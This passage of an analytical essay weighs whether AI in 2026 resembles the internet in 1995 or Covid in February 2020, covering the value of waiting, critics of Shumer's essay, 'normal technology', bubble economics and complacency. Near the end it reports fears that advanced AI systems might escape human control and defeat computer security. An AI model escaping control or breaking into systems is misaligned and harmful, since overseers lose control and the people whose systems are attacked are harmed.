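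Errors in estimating C and L may make the problem worse. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and often short term, while the costs of failing to act are harder to pin down and usually come later. An official who counts only the costs that are easy to measure will set the threshold too high.

### When waiting is worth it

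A planner who will know more next month can sometimes do better by waiting. In *Weather Information and Economic Decisions*, Nelson and Winter (1960) developed ways to put a dollar value on forecasts, including forecasts used in decisions made in stages. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher extended this kind of reasoning to irreversible choices, such as building on wild land, and showed that keeping such a choice open has a value of its own.

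In the earlier example, with a 12 per cent chance and a preparation cost of 1, preparing now costs 10.6 on average. Suppose that a study will reveal within a month whether the threat is real, and that preparing then would work just as well. The planner would pay for preparation only if the threat was real, so the average total would fall to 9.7. But if the delay halves the share of the loss that preparation can prevent, from 0.2 to 0.1, waiting costs 10.9 on average, and preparing now is better.

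Waiting is worth more when preparation is expensive. If preparation costs 10 and is just as effective after the delay, waiting costs 10.8 on average, compared with 12 for doing nothing and 19.6 for preparing at once. A month's wait saves 0.9 on the cheap precaution, but it makes the expensive one worth buying when it otherwise wouldn't be.

The case for waiting assumes that more information will arrive. In February 2020, US laboratories ran so few coronavirus tests that officials learned little by waiting. When cases double every three days, a week's delay also lets them grow fivefold. Arrow and Fisher's argument about irreversible choices applies to the harm from waiting too, since an epidemic's deaths cannot be reversed the way an order for masks can be cancelled.

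Planners can often prepare in stages instead of choosing between acting and waiting. Russell Alexander's 1976 proposal to stockpile swine flu vaccine would have allowed this. Production took months, so it had to begin early, but the injections could have waited for evidence that the virus was spreading.

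## Whether AI today resembles the internet in 1995 or February 2020

How much to prepare for AI, and how soon, depends partly on which past event it resembles. People who think others are underrating AI usually compare it to either the internet in 1995 or Covid in the last weeks before the lockdowns. A shopkeeper who ignored the internet in 1995 could open a website two years later and lose little, but a government that ignored the virus for a month could not make up the lost time.

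### Shumer's essay

Matt Shumer runs OthersideAI, a company that sells AI writing software. In February 2026 he posted an essay on X that got tens of millions of views within days. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), the shorter version printed in *Fortune*, asks readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed to have spent too long in a strange corner of the internet. Shumer thinks AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. He says he describes an app to a model in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work that needs no corrections. He thinks lawyers, accountants and other people who work on screens should expect the same within one to five years.

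The comparison doesn't depend on those four hours. In February 2020 the number of cases was small but doubling, official counts were too low because laboratories ran few tests, and the people closest to the outbreak noticed first. AI has a rough counterpart to each of these. The length of tasks that models can complete has been growing at a steady percentage rate. Many people judge AI by free versions that Shumer says are more than a year behind the paid ones. And programmers have noticed the change first. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, quoted a former head of the software consultancy Postlight who found coding tools halting and clumsy until November 2025. After that, according to this account, a bot could run for an hour and produce whole websites that were flawed but credible.

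Even Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, agrees that something changed. But in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, he points out that Shumer gives no data on how often the software fails, and that the METR time horizons Shumer relies on are for tasks a model completes only half the time. The horizons are much shorter at 80 per cent reliability.

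Marcus also cites a 2025 experiment in which METR had 16 experienced programmers work on their own projects and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is probably weak evidence about the ones Shumer was using. But the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed is a reason to distrust personal testimony such as "it's usually perfect".

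Shumer has a stake in being believed, since he sells AI products, invests in the field and tells readers to follow his account for advice on which model to use. Marcus also recalls that Shumer once made claims about his own model that others could not reproduce. These are good reasons to discount his account of his Monday, but they do not affect the arithmetic of doubling, which is the part of the comparison that matters. Scott Gottlieb was right to call for early action against the coronavirus in January 2020, even though he sat on the board of the drug company Pfizer.

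### Ceilings and bottlenecks

The technology broadcaster John Coogan replied in *AI Is Not Covid* on the day the essay appeared in *Fortune*. He objected that infections stopped growing exponentially. They followed a logistic curve, which levels off because a virus runs out of people to infect.

This is correct, but it would not have helped in February 2020, because a logistic curve is practically the same as an exponential one near the beginning. On a logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial growth rate, N is the number of people infected so far and K is the number who could ever catch the virus. With a million people to infect, an outbreak of 10,000 is still growing at 99 per cent of its original rate, and the rate halves only at 500,000. The first wave of Covid ended because people had stopped meeting each other, not because the virus had run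 out of people to infect. By the summer of 2020, only about 6 per cent of adults in England had antibodies.

Coogan is more persuasive on the more useful question of what might slow AI down long before it reaches any ceiling. He expects a series of S-shaped curves with bottlenecks between them, and time to adjust. A surgeon he knows may pay less for booking software, but patients will still want him to operate, and parents will not leave their children with a robot. One of Coogan's readers called AI a "reverse COVID" because people who work with their hands and face to face have the least to worry about, whereas in 2020 they were the most exposed. Telling everyone to act at once made sense for a virus that anybody could catch, but as far as jobs are concerned, AI justifies that advice only for some occupations.

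The privacy lawyer Pedro Pavón observes in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Covid spread regardless of institutions, while AI has to get through procurement cycles, regulation, liability rules and the inertia of large organisations.

People would lose little by following most of Shumer's advice, so the dispute over his analogy matters less than it seems. Saving money and being cautious about debt are worthwhile even if he is wrong, and a $20 subscription may be too. The biggest commitment is the hour of practice a day, which adds up to about 180 hours over six months, or $3,600 for someone who values an hour at $20. That might be reasonable for a paralegal but probably not for a roofer.

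### A tool that anyone can use

Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply in the same magazine, reject the pandemic comparison because it may scare people away from AI and lead frightened voters to push legislators into bad laws. Both work with the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for fewer restrictions on new technology. They notice a tension in Shumer's essay, where he laments that a few hundred people are shaping the future but also says he builds entire apps from a few sentences that anybody could have typed. They argue that AI, unlike a virus, can benefit people, so those who hide from it may miss something good. Their examples are a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's illness and find the right experts, and researchers at Dartmouth Health who use AI to pick out the most urgent messages from patients.

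AI's benefits do distinguish it from Covid. But a tool that everyone can use could still cause the job losses Shumer expects. If anyone can have an app by asking for it, people who make apps for a living will find it harder to charge for them, especially as the tool gets easier to use. Chilson and Frazier are also unfair to say that Shumer wants panicked, protective behaviour. He tells his readers to use AI every day, whereas people in 2020 protected themselves by avoiding contact.

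Their fear of bad policy would be a strong objection if they showed that the particular rules under discussion do more harm than they prevent. Instead they propose their own policies, including a "right to compute" law like Montana's and tax credits for training workers. These might be good ways to get more people to use AI, but they do nothing about a model that helps somebody break into a bank.

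### Stoll as a weapon against sceptics

The comparison with 1995 appears mostly in lists of past dismissals. *AI will fail*, by Ruben Hassid, collects more than forty, including those by Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman, and ranges from Socrates on writing to the head of Blockbuster on Netflix. It ends with recent remarks by AI sceptics, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that productivity gains will be small. The title is ironic, and Hassid sells AI workshops to companies. His list also includes the remarks attributed to Gates and Watson that nobody has been able to trace.

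A list like this leaves out the hyped technologies that never recovered. Sony and its rivals promoted 3D television around 2010, Google promoted computerised glasses in 2013, and in 2021 famous investors promised that NFTs, tokens recording ownership of digital items, would change business. Their backers were informed and had spent a lot of money. Stoll objected that online shopping was awkward and that few people wanted it, and anyone who made the same objections to these technologies would have been right.

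The list also contains a better argument. Hassid concedes that AI invents court cases and gives people six fingers, but replies that the first telephone calls and websites were terrible too. Stoll mistook fixable defects for permanent ones, so a sceptic who cites a defect in today's AI should give some reason to think it will last. Some defects have lasted longer than others. Coogan mentions six-fingered hands as a fault that people still cite after the software has improved, while the political scientist Yascha Mounk, an enthusiast, still found that chatbots would make up a quotation when they could not locate the real one. Checking which faults have been shrinking will tell a reader more than knowing that Stoll was wrong about bookshops.

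In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, Mounk compares the present to Manchester in the early nineteenth century, where anyone could see the factories going up. He argues against three kinds of "AI denialism". The first is that AI is incompetent, which he thinks is plainly false. The second is that AI is a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Mounk considers this beside the point, because a machine that does weeks of skilled work in moments will change the world however it works. The third is that AI will have little economic effect. He replies that large productivity gains take time because firms have to reorganise first.

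That last answer is sound, but it could be used to defend any technology against any disappointing statistic. It needs a date to be useful, and Mounk doesn't give one.

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer replies that people are always tempted to believe they live at a special moment, and he counts Mounk as an example. He attributes this temptation to consciousness itself, which makes everybody feel like the protagonist of reality. His argument is a useful reminder of the base rate, because most generations that expected the world to be transformed were disappointed. But it applies equally to the people in Manchester in 1820 who correctly believed that their moment was special.

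The word "denialist", used by the other side, has a similar weakness. Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), a response to an article by the head of an AI company, argues that the label lets people declare victory without answering an argument. Attributing a belief to grief, vanity or wishful thinking doesn't show whether it is true.

### AI as "normal technology"

The most developed alternative to both comparisons comes from two Princeton computer scientists. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offer the phrase as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue against treating AI as something like a separate species that may soon be superintelligent. The journalist Derek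 Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarises their view as placing AI in the lineage of electricity, the car and the internet.

Their argument about speed divides the rise of a technology into stages. A review in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend new scholarship, gives an example. Building a new language model is *invention*. Using the model to power a better legal research tool is *innovation*. Persuading law firms to adopt the tool is *diffusion*, which takes the longest. Narayanan's World Bank slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, stress the "big gap between models and products", so testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

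Electricity shows why new technologies can spread so slowly. Factory owners first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor that drove the same belts and shafts, and they gained little. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor and owners could lay out the building to suit the work. *Fact checking AI claims*, by Weeks, who directs AI communications at the insurer Manulife, puts the whole change at 50 years. She adds that Morgan Stanley took two years to get an AI assistant from pilot to full use among its financial advisers. AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because most offices already have computers and internet connections. But even a rich and willing bank took far longer than the three weeks in the February 2020 comparison.

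It isn't obvious what would refute the thesis that AI is a normal technology. In their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor find it strange that people came round to their view after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5, because one product should not settle such a question. They also admit that contradictory worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold them. If electricity counts as normal, so will nearly any outcome that takes several decades. The testable part of the thesis is its prediction that AI's effects will take that long.

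One reply, *AI is not normal technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. They probably would, but that isn't evidence that the essay is wrong, and neither is the label "denialist".

A more serious difficulty is that two of the things people worry about can happen before AI is widely adopted. AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is finished, without having to persuade any customers, and METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 attributed most of a recent speed-up to this. A model that is good at breaking into computers is also dangerous even when only a few people have it. Slow adoption by law firms is good evidence about the market for lawyers but very little evidence about either of these risks.

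### The comparison feature by feature

| Feature | Internet, 1995 | Covid, February 2020 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of growth | Subscriptions doubled about once a year | Cases outside China doubled about every four days | Length of tasks models can complete has doubled about every four months |
| Depth of use | One online user in five went online daily | Infection required no choice | About one worker in seven uses generative AI daily |
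| Limits on spread | Slow modems, homes without computers | Contact between people | Electricity, chips, liability, the need to check the output |
| Who gave warnings | Companies selling access, and Stoll, who was selling a book | Mostly epidemiologists and former officials | Founders and investors, but also independent researchers |
| Whether error is reversible | Mostly: latecomers could catch up | No: deaths and lost weeks were permanent | Mostly for users, possibly not for a serious accident |

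The top row compares unlike things, since the first two entries describe how fast something spread and the third describes how capable AI became. AI companies' sales are a closer match for online-service subscriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized sales rose from roughly $30 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $100 billion in July 2026, so they also doubled about every four months. That is three times as fast as the online services of 1995 but much slower than the virus. Part of the growth comes from existing customers spending more, so the number of users has probably grown more slowly.

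The last row matters most for deciding what to do. A company that puts off buying AI tools for a year can buy better ones next year, probably for less. In that respect it resembles the shopkeeper in 1995, and waiting is often sensible. A government deciding whether to require safety tests before a powerful model goes into use is closer to the health minister in February 2020, because a company cannot recall a model once strangers have copied it.

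### Wide use and small measured effects

AI in 2026 resembles the internet in 1995 quite closely in one respect, which is that many people use it but its effects are hard to find in company accounts. Weeks reports a 2026 survey of chief executives by the accounting firm PwC, in which 56 per cent of companies investing in AI had seen no return. Only 12 per cent had gained both higher revenue and lower costs, and about a third fell in between. Roughly a fifth were using AI extensively in their main products and services, and 14 per cent of workers used generative AI every day.

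A doubter in 1995 could also have pointed to widespread computer use and slow productivity growth, just before that growth sped up for eight years. Weak early figures therefore do not rule out a boom today. They are not evidence that one is coming either, since a survey could be just as disappointing in the third year of a technology that will never raise profits.

Researchers could find out which is happening by comparing companies that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late, as pollsters did with internet users in 1996. If firms that adopted AI in 2023 report much better returns than firms that adopted it last year, the low average returns probably reflect inexperience. If the early adopters are doing no better, the sceptics have a stronger case. The comparison would need to account for the tendency of keen and well-run firms to adopt first.

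TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025), by the historian Kate Flach, contrasts how companies have sold the two technologies. In the 1990s they promised households leisure and education, at a time when about 40 per cent of American homes had a computer and 98 per cent had a television. AI companies increasingly sell to employers, some of whom then require their staff to use the product. Wide use is therefore weaker evidence of value than it was in 1995, when nearly everyone who went online at home had chosen to and was paying for it. It is still some evidence, because about three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 came from individual subscribers, who had also chosen to pay.

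Technology companies also plan to spend far more on data centres than anyone spent to bring people online in 1995. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, noted in February that the four biggest platform companies had announced plans to spend about $650 billion in a year, mostly on data centres. If the equipment lasts five years, companies would have to earn back $130 billion a year to recover one year of such spending, and $650 billion a year to recover five years of it. The combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic would need to grow several times over to support that, although the data centres also serve other customers.

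### A bubble and a lasting technology

Critics often cite high spending and poor returns as evidence that AI is a bubble, and enthusiasts reply that the internet survived its own bubble. Both can be right. Mounk argues that the crash of 2000 was only a temporary downturn, because the NASDAQ, the American share index dominated by technology companies, is now four times higher than before the crash. But a fourfold rise over 25 years is about 5.7 per cent a year, and people who bought at the peak waited 15 years to get their money back. Cisco, which makes network equipment, did not regain its spring 2000 share price until December 2025, although the internet had by then done nearly everything its admirers hoped.

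An investor and a planner therefore need different information. Falling share prices would show that buyers had paid too much for future profits, not that the software had stopped working. A student who abandoned computing in 2001 because of the crash misread the evidence. According to TIME, OpenAI told its investors to expect losses of $44 billion before it made a profit in 2029. Such a company could go bankrupt while its customers kept using the product, which another company would then sell.

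Evans describes investors who feared two outcomes at once in February. They worried that AI spending would never pay off, but they also sold shares in one industry after another, most recently property services, for fear that AI would ruin it. He thought most of these "scare trades" made little sense. The two fears are compatible, though, because AI could destroy software firms' profits while competition between AI companies keeps those companies' profits low.

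An AI crash would be worse than the dot-com crash in one respect. When telecoms companies failed after 2000, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground, and later businesses used them cheaply for many years. AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a crash would leave behind buildings and power connections, but less that later businesses could use.

### Usefulness, economic effect and danger

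People who say that others are dismissing AI may be talking about its usefulness, its effect on the economy or its dangers, and evidence about one of these can be irrelevant to another. For example, PwC's figures on returns have no bearing on whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and a model's ability to do that isn't evidence that accountants will lose their jobs.

Stoll best illustrates how a sceptic can be wrong about a technology's usefulness but right about its harms, which people who quote him against AI sceptics usually overlook. Axios' *A much lambasted forecast proves out* (2017) argues that the scientific and technology community owes him a massive apology because he foresaw an internet of "handles, harassment, and anonymous threats", though he was wrong about shopping. An AI sceptic who learned from both predictions would be careful about saying that a product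 will never be useful, and would keep talking about its harms. In a 1995 *Financial Times* interview that Elon University has on file, Stoll said he was not against the internet and only wanted people to be as sceptical of it as they were of nuclear power and genetic engineering.

Hassid's list includes a similar case, Thomas Edison's 1886 prediction that the alternating current sold by his rival Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months. Hassid counts this as a mistake because alternating current became the world's standard, but commercial success does not refute a warning about safety. Alternating current did kill people, which is why engineers developed fuses, earthing and wiring codes.

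The present debate includes nearly every combination of views. Chilson and Frazier think AI is enormously useful and fear regulation more than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a large economic effect that arrives slowly, and doubt the story about superintelligence. Marcus doubts that general AI is near, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he still wants society to work much harder on safety, because even ten or twenty years would not be a lot of time. Anyone who called him a dismisser because he mocks short deadlines would be wrong about his view of safety work, which is the view that matters most for preparation.

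### No alarm

Both comparisons encourage people to wait for a moment when the truth becomes obvious. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no such moment will come. He began with the students who sat in a smoke-filled room. He pointed out that people learn little about a fire from an alarm that they couldn't learn from the smoke, but the alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought there would be no such agreed signal for general AI, so people would go on looking calm in front of one another until it was too late.

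Yudkowsky's evidence was partly historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. If the people doing the work can be that wrong two years beforehand, outsiders should not expect a clear warning. Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said he was confident that no program would get 80 or 90 per cent of Winograd schemas right in that time. These are sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The forecast held, but a program reached about 90 per cent within a year after the deadline.

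Yudkowsky's historical cases have a selection effect because he picked only inventions that arrived. Experts also gave no alarm about inventions that didn't arrive, such as undersea cities, which they thought were decades away. We would therefore see the same lack of alarm whether general AI was two years away or fifty. His conclusion about planning still holds, because people who wait for experts to agree that general AI is close will be unprepared if it arrives without that agreement.

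The anonymous essay *The Day It Becomes Obvious* (2026) predicts the opposite. It forecasts a "March 11, 2020" moment for AI between late 2026 and the middle of 2027, a week or two in which the public suddenly finds the change undeniable. On that day in 2020, the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, the NBA suspended its season and the actor Tom Hanks announced that he had the virus, all within hours. The essay calls its forecast testable but gives no measure of "undeniable", and Metcalfe's prediction of a collapse had the same problem. The example also supports Yudkowsky more than it supports the forecast, because by the time the alarm came in March 2020, the virus had been spreading through Europe and America for weeks.

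In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, the journalist Max Read doubts that there will be a reckoning. He prefers to compare AI to the internet or to the decline of manufacturing in rich countries, processes that took decades and had "no day of judgment" on which the losers of the argument had to apologise. Their clearest effects were social and political, so people who watched only the economic statistics missed much of what was happening. Read also thinks the popularity of the pandemic comparison shows that opinion is converging, since fewer people now call AI a scam and fewer talk about an imminent singularity. That was a fair description of opinion in February. He expected excitement to fade by late 2026 or early 2027, once people had found the limits of the new tools, but sales and test scores were still climbing in the autumn.

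### Whether complacency is the right word

The companies building the most advanced AI are clearly not dismissing its risks. By late 2026, laboratories had themselves called for slower development. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an essay unfriendly to the industry, describes Anthropic executives who seem to have scared themselves. They feared that their Mythos model could defeat computer security and that the most advanced systems might escape human control.

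Cynics reply that a company selling a product has an incentive to call it frighteningly powerful, and that a leader in any race would like the others to slow down. Both motives are plausible, but a sincere company might behave the same way. Suppose two laboratories would each prefer that both slow down, but each expects to lose customers and staff if it slows down alone. Each will then call for restraint and keep going, even if everyone involved is sincere. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the laboratories' statements which explanation is right. Commitments that require sacrifice and that outsiders can verify would be better evidence. Anthropic took a step in that direction when it let METR assess its research, but weakened that step by removing much of the best evidence.

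People can acknowledge a danger and still be complacent about it, as British pandemic planning showed. This is the most useful parallel between Covid and AI, more useful than any similarity in their growth curves. A public call to slow AI development could have the same effect as the assurances British ministers received in early 2020 if it persuades everyone else that the problem is being handled.

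Mounk offers a small example of how this happens. He is convinced that AI is, if anything, underhyped, but admits that he finds it hard to act on this belief. He isn't a programmer, he doesn't know whom to talk to, and most of what his magazine publishes has nothing to do with AI. Another essay about denialists would not remove these obstacles, because none of them is a form of denial.

Whether "complacent" is the right word depends on who is deciding and what a precaution would cost. It is too harsh for a company that has looked at the PwC figures and decided to wait a year. But it fits a hospital that knows AI is making hacking easier and still hasn't tested its backups, because the test is cheap and would be worth doing even if the warnings about AI were exaggerated. For laboratories and governments, the twelve actions that followed Exercise Alice suggest checking who is responsible for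 each precaution they have publicly endorsed, when it is due and whether it is finished.
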